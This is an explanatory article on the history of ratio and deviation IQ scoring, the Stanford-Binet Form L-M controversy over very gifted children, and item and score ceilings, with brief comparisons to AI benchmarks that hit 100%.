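# Scoring beyond the top of the test: ratio IQ, deviation IQ and AI systems that exceed their benchmarks

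## What are ratio and deviation IQs, and why did one replace the other?

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a single number that summarises how well someone did on a set of reasoning, memory and vocabulary tasks, on a scale where 100 is average. Psychologists have calculated it in two ways. At first they divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied the result by 100, which gives a ratio IQ. Later they ranked the test-taker against other people of the same age and converted that rank into a score, which gives a deviation IQ. People routinely compare the two because both are called IQ and centre on 100, but an IQ of 160 means something different on each scale.

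The difference between ratio and deviation IQs matters most for the highest scorers, because a test may have too few hard questions for them or its scoring tables may not go high enough. AI developers now face a similar problem. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking the answers, that people use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right, so it cannot go above 100. Psychologists ran into similar limits decades earlier when they tested children, using tests descended from a French scale of 1905.

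### Mental age and the quotient

The psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon began with thirty tasks in order of difficulty, according to EBSCO's *Alfred Binet*. In 1908 Binet published a longer version that sorted the tasks by age, from three to thirteen. He assigned each task to the age at which most children could do it but most children a year younger could not. Examiners could then give results as ages, which any parent understood. An early English-language account, *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence*, gives the example of a seven-year-old who passes only the tests for five-year-olds and younger children and is therefore two years behind. Other psychologists soon named this measure mental age, meaning the age at which the average child performs as the tested child did.

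To calculate a child's mental age, the examiner adds up credits for the tasks the child passes. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published an American revision in 1916, the Stanford-Binet, which was the most popular intelligence test in the United States for decades. From the three-year level to the ten-year level, it had six tasks per year of age, each worth two months. Suppose a girl who has just turned six passes everything up to and including the eight-year level, then four of the nine-year tasks and two of the ten-year tasks. Her mental age is eight years plus eight months plus four months, which comes to nine years.

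How impressive is a lead of three years? That depends on her age, and the same goes for a lag. Terman pointed out that a three-year-old who is one year behind has a serious delay, while a ten-year-old who is one year behind is only a little below average. The German psychologist William Stern had already suggested a way round this. As the encyclopedia entry *Stern, Louis William* puts it, he replaced the difference between mental and actual age with the ratio of one to the other. Terman multiplied by 100 to get rid of the decimals:

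ratio IQ = 100 × (mental age ÷ actual age)

The six-year-old who performs like an average nine-year-old therefore has a ratio IQ of 100 × 9/6, or 150.

Stern recalled in 1925, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, that he had wanted "a kind of intellectual constant", a number that would stay the same as the child grew. Terman expected a child who is one year behind at age three to be two years behind at six, three at nine and four at twelve. The quotient stays at 67 throughout, even though the gap quadruples.

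Part of this constancy comes from how the test is built, as Stern conceded to a critic, W. Peters. If the average six-year-old has a mental age of seven on the test, some tasks are too easy for their assigned age level, and the test builder moves them down until the average six-year-old scores at six. An average quotient of 100 at every age therefore shows only that the test was calibrated properly. Terman needed three rounds of moving tasks and rescoring the answers of about a thousand children to achieve this. Earlier versions of the scale had been too easy at the younger ages and too hard at the older ones. Terman estimated that an ordinary child's IQ on them would have fallen from 110 or 115 at age five to 85 or 90 at fourteen.

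Stern cared whether a child would get the same quotient when tested again years later, and the American results impressed him. A child's second IQ was within five points of the first about half the time, and it differed by fifteen points or more in only about one case in twenty. For schoolchildren, over a few years, the quotient was roughly as stable as Stern had hoped.

### Where the quotient broke down

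Ratio IQ had an obvious problem with adults. Average test performance rises through childhood and flattens in the mid-teens, but age keeps increasing. Someone who performs like an average sixteen-year-old has a ratio IQ of 100 at sixteen. With no change in ability, the same person's score drops to 80 at twenty and 40 at forty.

Terman dealt with this by treating everyone over sixteen as sixteen, so an eighteen-year-old and a sixty-year-old who both had a mental age of twelve would both score 75. This stops IQ from falling as adults get older, but it makes every adult's IQ depend on the choice of sixteen. In *Condensed guide for the Stanford revision of the Binet-Simon intelligence tests*, Terman (1920) admitted that army data pointed to a lower age, but kept sixteen until a properly unselected group of adults could be tested. Researchers did not agree on the right age. Decroly's *At what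 Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?* contrasts American group tests, which put the end of growth at thirteen or fourteen, with the view of Cyril Burt in London, who had devised tests for children of sixteen. The choice matters because an adult with a mental age of fourteen has an IQ of 88 if the divisor is sixteen, but 100 if it is fourteen.

A score takes its meaning from a norm group, the sample of people whose results define what counts as average, high or low. Terman's norm group for children was respectable for its time. He picked schools in communities of average social status and tested every pupil within two months of a birthday, whatever their grade. For the upper end he relied on 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrant men, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students, who were not a cross-section of American adults. When the army tested recruits in the First World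 War, some people concluded that the average adult had a mental age of twelve or thirteen. The journalist Walter Lippmann rightly ridiculed the idea. Mental age means matching the average person of some age, so the average adult must have the mental age of an adult. The army's results were at least as good a basis for the norms as Terman's few hundred people.

L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, agreed with Lippmann and went further. In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), he argued that the whole concept of mental age was a failure and that changing the divisor would not fix it. He began with an ambiguity that most testers had missed. A child's mental age can mean the age at which the average score equals the child's score, or the average age of all the people who get that score. The two definitions give different numbers because age and test performance are not perfectly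 correlated. Similarly, if you look up the average weight for your height, and then the average height of people who have that weight, you do not get your own height.

Testers mostly matched a child's score to the average score at each age, which is also the definition above. This method doesn't give adults a single mental age. If the average score is the same at every age from sixteen to forty, that score matches every mental age in that range. One can fix this by always taking the lowest age that fits, as Thurstone allowed. Averaging the ages of everybody who gets the score is worse. A typical adult score might then give a mental age of thirty-five or so, and that figure would shift with the number of people of each age the researcher happened to include.

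Even with that fix, the definition provides no mental age above sixteen if average scores stop rising then, because no older age group does better. Yet many people, including some quite young children, outscore the average adult, and the examiner has to record a mental age for them. Terman made higher mental ages possible by adding six "average adult" tasks worth five months each and six "superior adult" tasks worth six months each. Someone who passed every task on the test received a mental age of nineteen and a half.

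No age group, including nineteen-year-olds, performs at that level on average. Of 62 adults and older high-school pupils whose results Terman plotted, only three reached a mental age of eighteen. The "years" above the adult average are therefore extrapolations. In childhood, credits in years have meaning because average performance rises with age, but the scale keeps adding them after that rise has stopped.

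Bright children reach this region early. The girl with a ratio IQ of 150 at six has to gain a year and a half of mental age every year to keep it. The table shows what she would need at each age, next to the highest quotient that the credits of the 1916 test allow.

| Actual age | Mental age needed for a ratio IQ of 150 | Ratio IQ for passing every task (mental age 19½) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 325 |
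| 8 | 12 | 244 |
| 10 | 15 | 195 |
| 12 | 18 | 163 |
| 14 | 21 | 139 |
| 16 and over | 24 | 122 |

By the age of eleven or so she has passed the average adult, and her IQ starts to depend on extrapolated credits. At fourteen she cannot score 150 even if she makes no mistakes, so her IQ has to fall however her mind develops. Stern had noted in a footnote that the IQ decreases as development draws to a close.

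Extrapolation also produced implausible figures in the other direction. In 1937, according to Time's *Education*, the "current champion" was an anonymous nine-year-old in Brooklyn with a supposed IQ of 230, which implies a mental age of almost twenty-one. A nine-year-old who passed everything on the 1916 test could score at most 217, so either he took it when he was younger, the examiner used another scale, or someone extrapolated beyond the last question. Terman had little confidence in many such reports.

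A less visible defect affected ordinary schoolchildren as well. The usual measure of how widely scores scatter around their average is the standard deviation; when scores follow the familiar bell-shaped normal curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. For ratio IQs at a given age,

standard deviation of IQ = 100 × (standard deviation of mental age ÷ actual age)

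The spread of ratio IQs stays the same from age to age only if the spread of mental ages grows in proportion to actual age. For example, if the standard deviation of mental age is one year among six-year-olds, it must be two years among twelve-year-olds. There is no reason to expect a set of test tasks to produce this pattern.

Terman believed that the spread of IQs on his test was the same at every age. Among 905 children aged five to fourteen, the middle half of the IQs lay between about 93 and 108, and he found practically the same range at each age. But he had only 80 to 120 children of each age, and about one child in a hundred in his sample reached 130, so each age group held perhaps one such child. With groups that small, he could tell that the middle of the distribution was steady but could learn almost nothing about its ends.

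The data in the manual for the Stanford-Binet's third edition were less reassuring. In *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (2003), a bulletin for the test's publisher, gifted-assessment specialist Deborah Ruf noted "tremendous variability" from age to age in both the average score and the number of children at various percentile levels. She attributed this to the spurts and plateaus of intellectual growth.

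Suppose ratio IQs average 100 at two ages, but the standard deviation is 14 at the first and 19 at the second. If the scores follow the normal curve, about 1.6% of children at the first age reach 130, compared with about 5.7% at the second. A school that admits pupils to a special class at 130 would accept more than three times as large a share of the second group, and the scores alone would not reveal the difference. Ruf names this inconsistency across ages as the main reason publishers gave up the ratio IQ.

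### Scoring by rank

Thurstone proposed dropping mental age and instead reporting where a child stands among children of the same age, either as a percentile (the percentage of age peers who score lower) or as a number of standard deviations above or below the age group's average. The same method would work for adults, since they have age peers too.

Thirteen years later David Wechsler, an American psychologist, put a scheme of this kind into a widely used test. His book *The measurement of adult intelligence* (1939) presented the first scale constructed specifically for adults. Most tests then given to adults had no norms for anyone over eighteen. Wechsler dropped the quotient because any divisor chosen for an adult would be arbitrary, whereas comparing people of the same age requires only a norm group of that age. He scored people against norms for their own age and fitted the results to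 a normal curve. A version for children followed in 1949, and by the 1960s Wechsler's tests had overtaken the Stanford-Binet.

The calculation runs as follows. The examiner counts up the points a child earns, which gives the raw score. The test's norm table shows what share of the norm group at that age scored lower. Next comes the step that makes the score a deviation IQ: find the point on the normal curve that has the same share of the curve below it. That point, measured in standard deviations from the centre, is z. Finally,

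deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

A child who outscores 50% of age peers has a z of 0 and an IQ of 100. Outscoring 84% gives a z of about 1 and an IQ of 115, and outscoring 98% gives a z of about 2.05 and an IQ of 131. The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. The procedure does not divide by age, but the score kept the name "quotient".

The deviation IQ of the six-year-old with a mental age of nine depends on how many six-year-olds do as well as the average nine-year-old. If one in 200 does, her deviation IQ is about 139; if one in 2,000 does, it is about 149. The two scales matched only loosely in Terman's 1916 sample, where a ratio IQ of 130 marked off roughly the top 1% of children. On the normal curve, the top 1% begins at a deviation IQ of 135, and a deviation IQ of 130 takes in the top 2.3%.

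The deviation IQ gave psychologists a score with the same meaning at every age. If the norms are sound, an IQ of 130 marks the top 2.3% of an age group, whether the person is six, thirty or seventy. Adults' scores no longer fell just because they got older, and selecting children for special classes by IQ no longer favoured one year group. Scores from different tests also became easier to compare, since each could be converted to a percentile.

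The switch to deviation IQs removed any indication of the level a person had reached, so the score alone doesn't show which tasks they can do. A six-year-old and a thirty-year-old can both have an IQ of 100, though the adult can follow a newspaper article and the child is still learning to read. A child who learns an enormous amount in a year ends the year with the same IQ if all the other children in the class learn as much.

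Thurstone had a partial answer to this. The same tables that place an eight-year-old at the 70th percentile of eight-year-olds can also show that the child would stand at, say, the 50th percentile of ten-year-olds, so the data still contain the information that the quoted IQ leaves out. The fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, from 2003, reports age equivalents alongside the IQ. But age equivalents still work poorly for adults. Ruf notes that vocabulary can keep growing for much of life while working memory peaks in early to middle adulthood, so adults can't be placed on a single scale of ages.

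The deviation IQ replaced one kind of extrapolation with another. With mental age, testers had extended childhood growth past the age at which it stops. With the deviation IQ, they extend the tail of a distribution past the highest scorer in the norm group. If that group has 200 nine-year-olds, a common convention gives the top scorer a z of about 2.8 and an IQ of 142, and no child in the group scored higher. On the normal curve, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or above, but the norm group for the 2003 Stanford-Binet had 4,800 people, from toddlers to people in their eighties. That is too few to locate 160 by counting people, so the publisher has to fit a curve to the scores it has and read off values further out.

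### Form L-M, the halfway formula

The Stanford-Binet kept its mental ages for longer than its rivals did. Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill prepared a third edition, Form L-M, which came out in 1960, after Terman's death, with revised norms in the early 1970s. The examiner still worked out a mental age and a ratio, and then corrected the ratio for the child's age:

revised IQ = (ratio IQ − mean) × K + 100

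The mean here is the average ratio IQ at the child's exact age, which is always close to 100. The examiner looks up K, a number close to 1, in a table. Terman and Merrill wanted a standard deviation of 16 at every age, so K has to be roughly 16 divided by the actual standard deviation at that age. In the invented example above, K is 1.14 at the age with the narrow spread and 0.84 at the age with the wide one. Two children with a ratio IQ of 130 then get deviation IQs of 134 and 125, and the higher one goes to the child whose ratio IQ is rarer for their age.

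The manual called the result a deviation IQ, which has confused people ever since. Modified ratio IQ is the better name, because the formula subtracts one number from every score and multiplies the result by another, which shifts and stretches the distribution but keeps its shape. If ratio IQs have a long upper tail, the revised scores do too. Wechsler's method instead uses ranks to force the norm group's scores into a normal curve, whatever their original distribution.

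Terman and Merrill assumed that their scores were already normally distributed. They wrote that an IQ of 116, one standard deviation above average, stood at about the 84th percentile. The assumption may well hold near the middle of the range, but it fails further up if Ruf is right that practitioners who used Form L-M found far more very high scores than the normal curve allows. A very bright child's revised IQ still shows how far the child is from average, in roughly the old units, but it can't be used to work out how rare the score is. Even so, some psychologists who work with gifted children came to prefer the revised IQ.

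### Item ceilings and score ceilings

Psychologists call it a ceiling effect when many test-takers score at or near the maximum, which hides real differences between them. For example, an exam on which half the class gets full marks may show who has mastered the material, but it cannot rank the best students.

The word "ceiling" can refer to two limits, and much confusion about high IQs comes from treating them as one. The item ceiling is the point above which a test has no questions hard enough to tell people apart. The score ceiling is the highest number the scoring tables can report, however hard the questions are.

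On the 1916 Stanford-Binet, everyone faced the same hardest tasks, so the item ceiling was the same for everyone, but the highest possible score was 325 for a child of six and 122 for an adult. No six-year-old was going to pass the superior adult tasks, so scores near 325 were out of reach in practice. An able adult could pass them all and still score only 122.

According to Ruf, Form L-M had a similar mix of strength and weakness. Its tables included very high scores, which gave it a reputation for a high ceiling, but the test could run out of hard questions for an exceptionally gifted child of ten or eleven, and even earlier for the most gifted. Although the tables went up to age twenty, very few clinicians could make practical use of the test with bright children over ten.

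Deviation IQ tests tend to have low score ceilings, usually between 150 and 160. If the table that converts raw scores to IQs stops at 160, two children with different raw scores can both receive 160. A longer table can help in this case, and the 2003 Stanford-Binet has an "Extended IQ" that runs in theory to 225. But if both children answered every question correctly, only harder questions can show which of them is ahead. A longer table can't, and neither can a more sophisticated statistical model such as item response theory, which estimates ability and question difficulty on one scale.

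On a benchmark that reports the percentage of correct answers, a system with a perfect score has reached both limits, because no questions are left to answer and the scale goes no higher. But if the last few questions are no harder than the rest, a rise from 97% to 99% may reflect fewer slips rather than new ability, and the item ceiling is then somewhat below 100%.

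## Why did some psychologists bring back an older test for very gifted children?

Most psychologists began to regard Form L-M as obsolete when the fourth edition of the Stanford-Binet appeared in 1986, but a few who specialised in very gifted children kept using it. They said the newer tests gave children of very different ability scores within a few points of each other, while Form L-M still separated them, and they blamed the newer tests' ceilings. They were partly right, but Form L-M scores are also in a different unit, and changing the unit can raise a high score a lot even if the child answers no harder questions.

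### The case for Form L-M

The psychologist Linda Silverman directed the Gifted Development Center in Denver, which tests children whose parents believe they are gifted. In *Lost*, a 1989 conference talk, she explained why she thought the newer tests missed the most able children. One reason was that test makers deliberately left out the hardest questions. Elizabeth Hagen, who helped write the fourth edition, had told her that a task is no use if 99.99% of an age group fail it. Hagen had worked with some puzzles that only children in gifted classes could solve, and said they didn't belong in an intelligence test because they were useless for everyone else. This decision was reasonable because examiners have limited time with each child, but it created an item ceiling for the children Silverman saw.

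The newer tests' scoring tables were also short, ending three or four standard deviations above average. Silverman recalled in *The Measurement of Giftedness* that the fourth edition was originally going to stop at 148. She called all three authors, and each told her the norm group had too few highly gifted children to justify going further. One of them, Robert Thorndike, agreed to extrapolate to 164, a score she considered virtually unattainable.

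The Wechsler tests have a maximum score on each subtest, which is a set of similar questions scored from 1 to 19. A score of 10 is average, and 19 is three standard deviations above average. A very gifted child may get 19 on several subtests, and those scores don't show how much higher the child could have scored without the limit.

Form L-M groups its tasks by age level instead of into subtests. The levels run from two to fourteen, followed by four adult levels. A six-year-old who keeps passing moves on to tasks for teenagers and adults and gets credit for them. In *Don't Throw Away the Old Binet* (1992), Silverman and Kearney also pointed out that a child can reach the top of Form L-M on one or two strengths, such as vocabulary or verbal reasoning, but has to be exceptional at nearly everything to score above 150 on the newer tests, because they average over many abilities.

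They admitted that the old test was sexist and dated (men in its questions earned $20 a week), that it was very hard to learn to give, and that its scoring relied on the examiner's judgement. They defended it because they knew of nothing better for these children.

In the comparisons they published, seven children in Maine who had scored between 139 and 155 on various newer tests then scored between 169 and 194 on Form L-M. In Denver, Silverman compared 20 children's scores on Form L-M and the WISC-III, the 1991 version of Wechsler's test for children. They averaged 173 on Form L-M and 134 on the WISC-III. The lowest Form L-M score, 151, was higher than the highest WISC-III score.

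The extra test was meant to help parents and schools decide what a child needed. In *Current Use of the Stanford Binet, Form L-M*, Gilman and Revel describe two children who both score 145 on the WISC-III. If the first also scores 145 on Form L-M, honours classes and perhaps skipping one grade may be enough. If the second scores 195 on Form L-M, Gilman and Revel expect serious difficulty in an ordinary school and suggest moving the child up several grades.

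### Who used it, and on what terms

Psychologists who favoured Form L-M used it as a second test. Silverman and Kearney recommended it for any child who scored 17, 18 or 19 on at least three subtests of a current test. By the late 1990s the Denver centre had a looser rule and offered it to children who reached the 99th percentile on two verbal subtests. Gilman and Revel, who worked there, list about a dozen practitioners in the United States and Australia who considered this accepted practice, along with the Los Angeles Unified School District.

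Riverside Publishing, which owned the test, had advised in its catalogues that Form L-M was primarily for research and that examiners should not use it to rank children. In December 1997 its director of psychological assessments, John Wasserman, wrote to Silverman that her continued use of the test was "reasonable and sound". Riverside agreed to drop the phrase about research from its 1998 catalogue and allowed examiners to use Form L-M for children at both extremes until a fifth edition was ready. It also invited Silverman to join the panel guiding that edition.

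The fifth edition came out in 2003. According to Silverman, examiners could still give Form L-M as a supplement if they acknowledged that its scores were on a different scale and not comparable with deviation IQs. The publisher preferred them to give the fifth edition as well.

### Too many high scores

In a 2003 bulletin for Riverside, Deborah Ruf accepted that children with higher scores on Form L-M were generally more able, and that the newer tests did not distinguish levels of ability as well. But she noted that Form L-M, despite its wide range of scores, ran out of hard questions for exceptionally gifted children of ten or eleven.

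Its defenders knew this. Silverman thought the test most valuable for children aged three to eleven, and Silverman and Kearney warned that a highly gifted child might pass its ceiling at nine. They mention one nine-year-old who scored over 229 and missed only two items, which left almost no room for a higher score. A ratio IQ of 229 at that age implies a mental age above twenty, in the part of the scale where the "years" are extrapolations.

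The other problem was how many children got such scores. On a normal curve with the test's standard deviation of 16, about one child in 100,000 scores above 168. Colorado had some 575,000 schoolchildren, so Silverman expected fewer than six such children in the state. Her centre had found more than 115 in ten years. Silverman reported in *What We Have Learned About Gifted Children* that by 2009 the centre had tested over 5,600 children, 87 of whom scored above 200. On the normal curve, about one person in five billion scores above 200. Selection can't explain the difference, even though the centre attracts gifted children and some families may have travelled a long way, because the whole world should contain only one or two people with such scores.

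Silverman concluded that the normal curve is wrong about very high ability. She had some support. Terman had found an excess of high scorers in the 1920s, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen accepted that there are more people above IQ 150 than the curve predicts. But Jensen said this excess was smaller than the one among very low scorers, and generally too small to detect in samples of fewer than two or three thousand people. Terman also acknowledged that the excess he found might come from flaws in the IQ technique.

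Ruf attributed the problem to the score, since a modified ratio IQ doesn't show how rare a child's ability is. The counts from Denver fit her explanation better, because a modest surplus of very able children could make scores of 160 somewhat more common than expected but could hardly produce 87 scores above 200. Some clinicians had attached percentiles to the old ratio scores, which Ruf later called technically incorrect in *More About IQ Scores*.

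### The age of the norms

Critics of Form L-M usually objected instead to its norms, which dated from 1972. The researcher James Flynn had shown in 1984 that average performance on IQ tests was rising by about 0.3 points a year, a trend now known as the Flynn effect. An examiner who gave Form L-M in the late 1990s was comparing a child with the children of about 25 years earlier, who had done less well on average. If the trend applied to gifted children too, the old norms would have added about eight points to the child's score.

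Silverman thought updated norms were the real problem. In her example, a five-year-old with a mental age of eight had an IQ of 165 on the 1960 norms and 153 on the 1972 norms. She then subtracted 13.5 points, the average gap between Form L-M and the fourth edition in a sample of 82 gifted children, and the child's score fell below 140. She argued that gifted children had lost about 25 points in 26 years, while an average child had lost only eight.

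But her average child was eight years old and her gifted child was five, so the two differ in age as well as ability. Thompson (1977), in *Consequences of using the 1972 Stanford‐Binet intelligence scale norms*, compared the scores of 228 children on both sets of norms and found support for the idea that the 1972 norms reflected unusually advanced performance by preschool children, so part of the 12-point drop may have come from the child's age. The further 13.5 points come from comparing two different tests, which differ in more than their norms.

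The publisher doubted that the Flynn effect reached the extremes. In the 1997 letter, Wasserman wrote that most of the change probably occurred near the average. Wasserman later left the company and, in *The Flynn Effect in Gifted Samples* (2007), still knew of no sound study that showed the effect in gifted children. Such a study is hard to do because the tests need enough difficult questions and must measure comparable things, and researchers must select the gifted children in the same way in each period. Better evidence followed, and an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* reported that scores at the high end had risen at a similar rate to those in the middle.

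So Form L-M's norms probably inflated high scores, by about three points for every ten years since they were set. Gilman and Revel had already pointed out that even the full correction was less than ten points, far too little to explain a 50-point gap. They were right, but they then attributed the whole remainder to Form L-M's higher ceiling.

### Matching the two scales

The publisher's equating table, which Ruf reprints, gives a way to check this. It matches selected scores on Form L-M with estimated scores on the fifth edition.

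| Form L-M | Fifth edition | Fifth edition compared with Form L-M |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63–74 | 8 to 19 points higher |
| 70 | 75–82 | 5 to 12 points higher |
| 85 | 86–91 | 1 to 6 points higher |
| 100 | 96–100 | 0 to 4 points lower |
| 115 | 105–110 | 5 to 10 points lower |
| 130 | 114–121 | 9 to 16 points lower |
| 145 | 122–133 | 12 to 23 points lower |

A score of 100 on Form L-M matches 96 to 100 on the fifth edition, and the gap grows to between 12 and 23 points at 145. If old norms were the main cause, the gap would be about the same at every level, and 100 would match about 91. Below average the gap reverses. A child who scores 55 on Form L-M scores higher on the fifth edition, and a lack of hard questions can't explain that, because a child at this level has not run out of them. Over this whole range, 15 points on Form L-M correspond to about 10 on the fifth edition, as one would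 expect if the two tests used units of different size.

However, the figures are "expected" scores, and if the publisher obtained them by predicting one score from the other, some shrinkage towards 100 would occur with any two tests whose scores aren't perfectly correlated. The table also stops at 145, where the dispute over very gifted children begins.

### Nineteen people who took both tests

Above 145 the best evidence in the bulletin is a list of 23 children and young adults, aged four to twenty-three, whom someone had already identified as gifted. For 19 of them Ruf gives scores on both tests. They averaged 154 on Form L-M and 128 on the fifth edition. Their scores on the old test run from 124 to 203, compared with 108 to 144 on the new one. The following three people show two kinds of disagreement:

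| | Fifth edition | Form L-M |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 144 | 203 |
| Person B | 142 | 138 |
| Person C | 123 | 178 |

A and B score almost the same on the fifth edition but 65 points apart on Form L-M. As Silverman's argument predicts, the newer test squeezes together two people whom the older one separates. A change of unit could also produce this pattern, if a point at the top of the newer scale represents a much larger difference in ability than a point on Form L-M.

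The scores of B and C are harder to explain. B is 19 points ahead of C on the fifth edition but 40 points behind on Form L-M. A difference in units cannot account for this, because stretching or squeezing a scale changes the distances between people but never their order. A ceiling cannot account for it either, because it may hide the better scorer's lead but does not put that person 19 points behind.

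Such reversals are common in the list. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put everyone in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, is about 0.40. Leaving out ties, the 19 people form 164 pairs, and the two tests put 58 of those pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 82 expected by chance.

A correlation of 0.40 is low for two tests of general intelligence, but these 19 people were all gifted, and measurement error accounts for more of the differences between scores in a group with a narrow range of ability. With so few people, the true correlation for others like them could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to just above 0.7. Some had also taken the tests years apart. Two boys scored 180 and 181 on Form L-M at about age six and later scored 131 and 126 on the fifth edition.

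Ruf reports that both boys' mothers had doubted the first result, and that the boys' school achievement was much lower than an IQ of 180 would suggest. B's mother also doubted her son's Form L-M score of 138, but because she thought it was too low. These stories favour the fifth edition, but they come from a bulletin meant to help users of Form L-M switch to that edition, and Ruf had helped to collect its norms. Silverman repeats a story that favours the old test, about a boy who scored 199 on Form L-M at seven and 203 on a retest. At fourteen, he got perfect marks on both parts of a national exam for high-school students.

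The tests also differ in content. About 60% of Form L-M consists of knowledge and reasoning questions, whereas the fifth edition gives equal weight to five areas, including working memory and spatial tasks. A highly verbal child with an ordinary memory may do far better on the older test. Gifted children's scores can differ even between two deviation IQ tests. Minton and Pratt (2006), in *Gifted and highly gifted students*, found that pupils in gifted programmes scored significantly lower on the fifth edition than on the WISC-III.

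### Harder questions or a different unit?

Most very gifted children do not score near the maximum of the newer tests. On the whole, they lose points on questions that the tests do contain, so a lack of hard questions is not the main reason for the gap. Silverman cites a group of 25 children who scored from 170 to over 235 on Form L-M but averaged 130 on the fifth edition, where the ordinary table goes up to 160. The fifth edition's norm group included a few people with scores above 200 on Form L-M, and according to Ruf, none of them scored above 148 on the new test. The Denver children averaged 134 on the WISC-III, also well below that test's maximum of 160.

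Some of those points were for speed. The psychologist Alan Kaufman calculated that a twelve-year-old who solved every problem on three of the WISC-III's puzzle subtests but earned no time bonuses would score below average on all three. The Denver group averaged 141 on the verbal half of the WISC-III and only 120 on the other half, which is heavily timed. Form L-M is almost untimed, so careful children did better on it for reasons unrelated to a ceiling.

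The Denver group and the 25 children also stood out for their scores on Form L-M, and any extreme score is partly luck. People who get an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, whichever tests they take, so these comparisons exaggerate the difference between the scales.

Scores on single subtests did reach their limits, even if the total score did not. Ruf describes a young man of nearly 18 with an IQ of 146 on the fifth edition who got the highest possible score on six of its ten subtests. On the WISC-IV, the successor to the WISC-III, examiners found children who earned at least 13 more points on the vocabulary subtest than the top score of 19 requires. Silverman offers this as proof that the test did not capture their full ability, but it also means that the test had harder questions and the children answered them. They had reached a score ceiling, and a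 longer scoring table would have been enough to give them credit.

The average gap between the two scores is 26 points for the 19 people who have both. Thirty years of ageing norms could account for about nine of these points, and the switch from a standard deviation of 16 to one of 15 for about three. The other 14 or so come from a mixture of the longer upper tail of ratio scores, differences in content, and luck. The list is too short to separate these causes, so exactly how much of the gap comes from the unit is unknown.

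The return to Form L-M did solve an item ceiling for young children. Ruf agrees that most deviation IQ tests had too few difficult questions for very able preschoolers, and Form L-M let a gifted four-year-old go on to tasks for much older children. The fifth edition removed much of this advantage by using one set of questions for everyone from the age of two to old age. Even in the 1990s, an exceptionally gifted eleven-year-old gained less from the old test, because it had few harder questions left. If such a child scored 140 on a Wechsler test and 180 on Form L-M, the extra 40 points came mostly from the choice of tasks and how the test turned answers into an IQ.

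## How else can a person who exceeds a test be measured?

Form L-M was only one way to measure a child who had outgrown the ordinary tests. Publishers lengthened the scoring tables of newer tests, which raised the score ceiling. Universities raised the item ceiling by giving twelve-year-olds a harder test, the college entrance exam that high-school students take. Psychologists also had statistical models that place people and questions on one scale. These models raise neither ceiling, but examiners can use them to work out how uncertain a very high score is.

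### Longer scoring tables

For the ordinary IQ on the fifth Stanford-Binet, an examiner adds up ten subtest scores, none of which can exceed 19. The experimental Extended IQ, which goes up to 225, is calculated without those subtest scores. According to *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (2014), the developers converted total raw scores directly into a measure of ability with the Rasch model, a formula that relates a person's ability to the difficulty of the questions. They then calculated norms for 30 age groups and put the results on the usual IQ scale.

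The norms are the weak point. Only one person in 31,600 scores above 160, so the publisher would have had to test about seven times as many people as it did to expect to find one. It has to assume that the normal curve continues in the same shape. If it does, only one person in about 25 quadrillion would score 225, and that is roughly 200,000 times the number of people who have ever lived.

Ruf estimated that only about 933 people in the United States would have an IQ above 160, or 11 to 15 children in each school grade. Both figures are about ten times too low. About one person in 31,600 should score above 160, which gives about 9,200 people in the 2003 population of some 290 million. The error is probably a misplaced decimal point, since 9,330 would be right for a population of 295 million. With about four million children in a grade, around 125 should score above 160. Such children are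 still so rare that Ruf's practical advice holds, and most examiners should not expect to meet one.

David Wechsler did not want his tests used to measure people at the extremes. Carolyn K.'s *What is Highly Gifted?* quotes Alan Kaufman's recollection that Wechsler rejected most of his attempts to add very easy or very hard questions. Wechsler said the scales were for people who score between 70 and 130, and that psychologists who wanted finer distinctions outside that range "should know better". But the publisher later issued extended norms for the WISC-IV in 2008 and, after requests from the National Association for Gifted Children, for the WISC-V in 2019. Silverman and Gilman, who had both defended Form L-M, helped to write the WISC-V norms.

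*Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) raises the highest subtest score from 19 to 28 and the highest composite score to 210. On the vocabulary subtest, which has a maximum of 54 raw points, the ordinary norms give a child who has just turned six a 19 for any score from 31 to 54. On the extended norms, 31 points still earn 19, but 49 or more earn 28. For a child of eleven and a half, 46 points earn 19 and a perfect 54 earns only 23, so the subtest doesn't have enough questions for a child of that age to reach 28.

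To try out the new norms, psychologists contributed the results of 108 highly gifted children, aged six to sixteen:

| | Average, ordinary norms | Average, extended norms | Highest, ordinary norms | Highest, extended norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 140.7 | 143.5 | 155 | 180 |
| Processing speed | 112.7 | 112.9 | 144 | 148 |
| Full Scale IQ | 134.9 | 136.3 | 156 | 162 |

The extension raised a few verbal scores considerably but changed the total very little. About 43% of the children gained Full Scale IQ points, but the average rose by less than 1.5 points. If the short table had been the main reason gifted children scored so much lower on the Wechsler tests than on Form L-M, a longer one should have closed more of the gap.

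The new scores also rest on extrapolation. A subtest score of 28 is six standard deviations above average, which on the normal curve means one child in a billion. The WISC-V norm group had 2,200 children, only 16 of whom reached 150 on any composite. The raw scores of the 108 gifted children show how such children perform, but the children weren't a random sample of the population, so the data can't show how rare those scores are. Raiford and colleagues support the new scores by reporting that experts found them to be as expected and that they separate highly gifted children better, though almost any longer table would separate them more.

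Carolyn K. suggests that parents who want to know whether a longer table could help their child ask the examiner two questions. The first is whether the child could have scored higher on the subtest by answering more items correctly. This checks for a score ceiling, which a longer table can raise. The second is whether the examiner stopped because the child had missed several items in a row or because there were none left. This checks for an item ceiling.

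### The same problem at the floor

Scoring tables also have a lower limit. On the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, the lowest subtest score is 1 and the lowest ordinary IQ is 40. The 2014 paper on intellectual disabilities covers 311 people with autism or fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition that causes intellectual disability. All had IQs below 70 and at least one subtest score of 1. On the verbal working memory subtest, 83% scored 1. People with very different raw scores could all receive a 1, and in the most extreme case every raw score from 0 to 24 became a 1.

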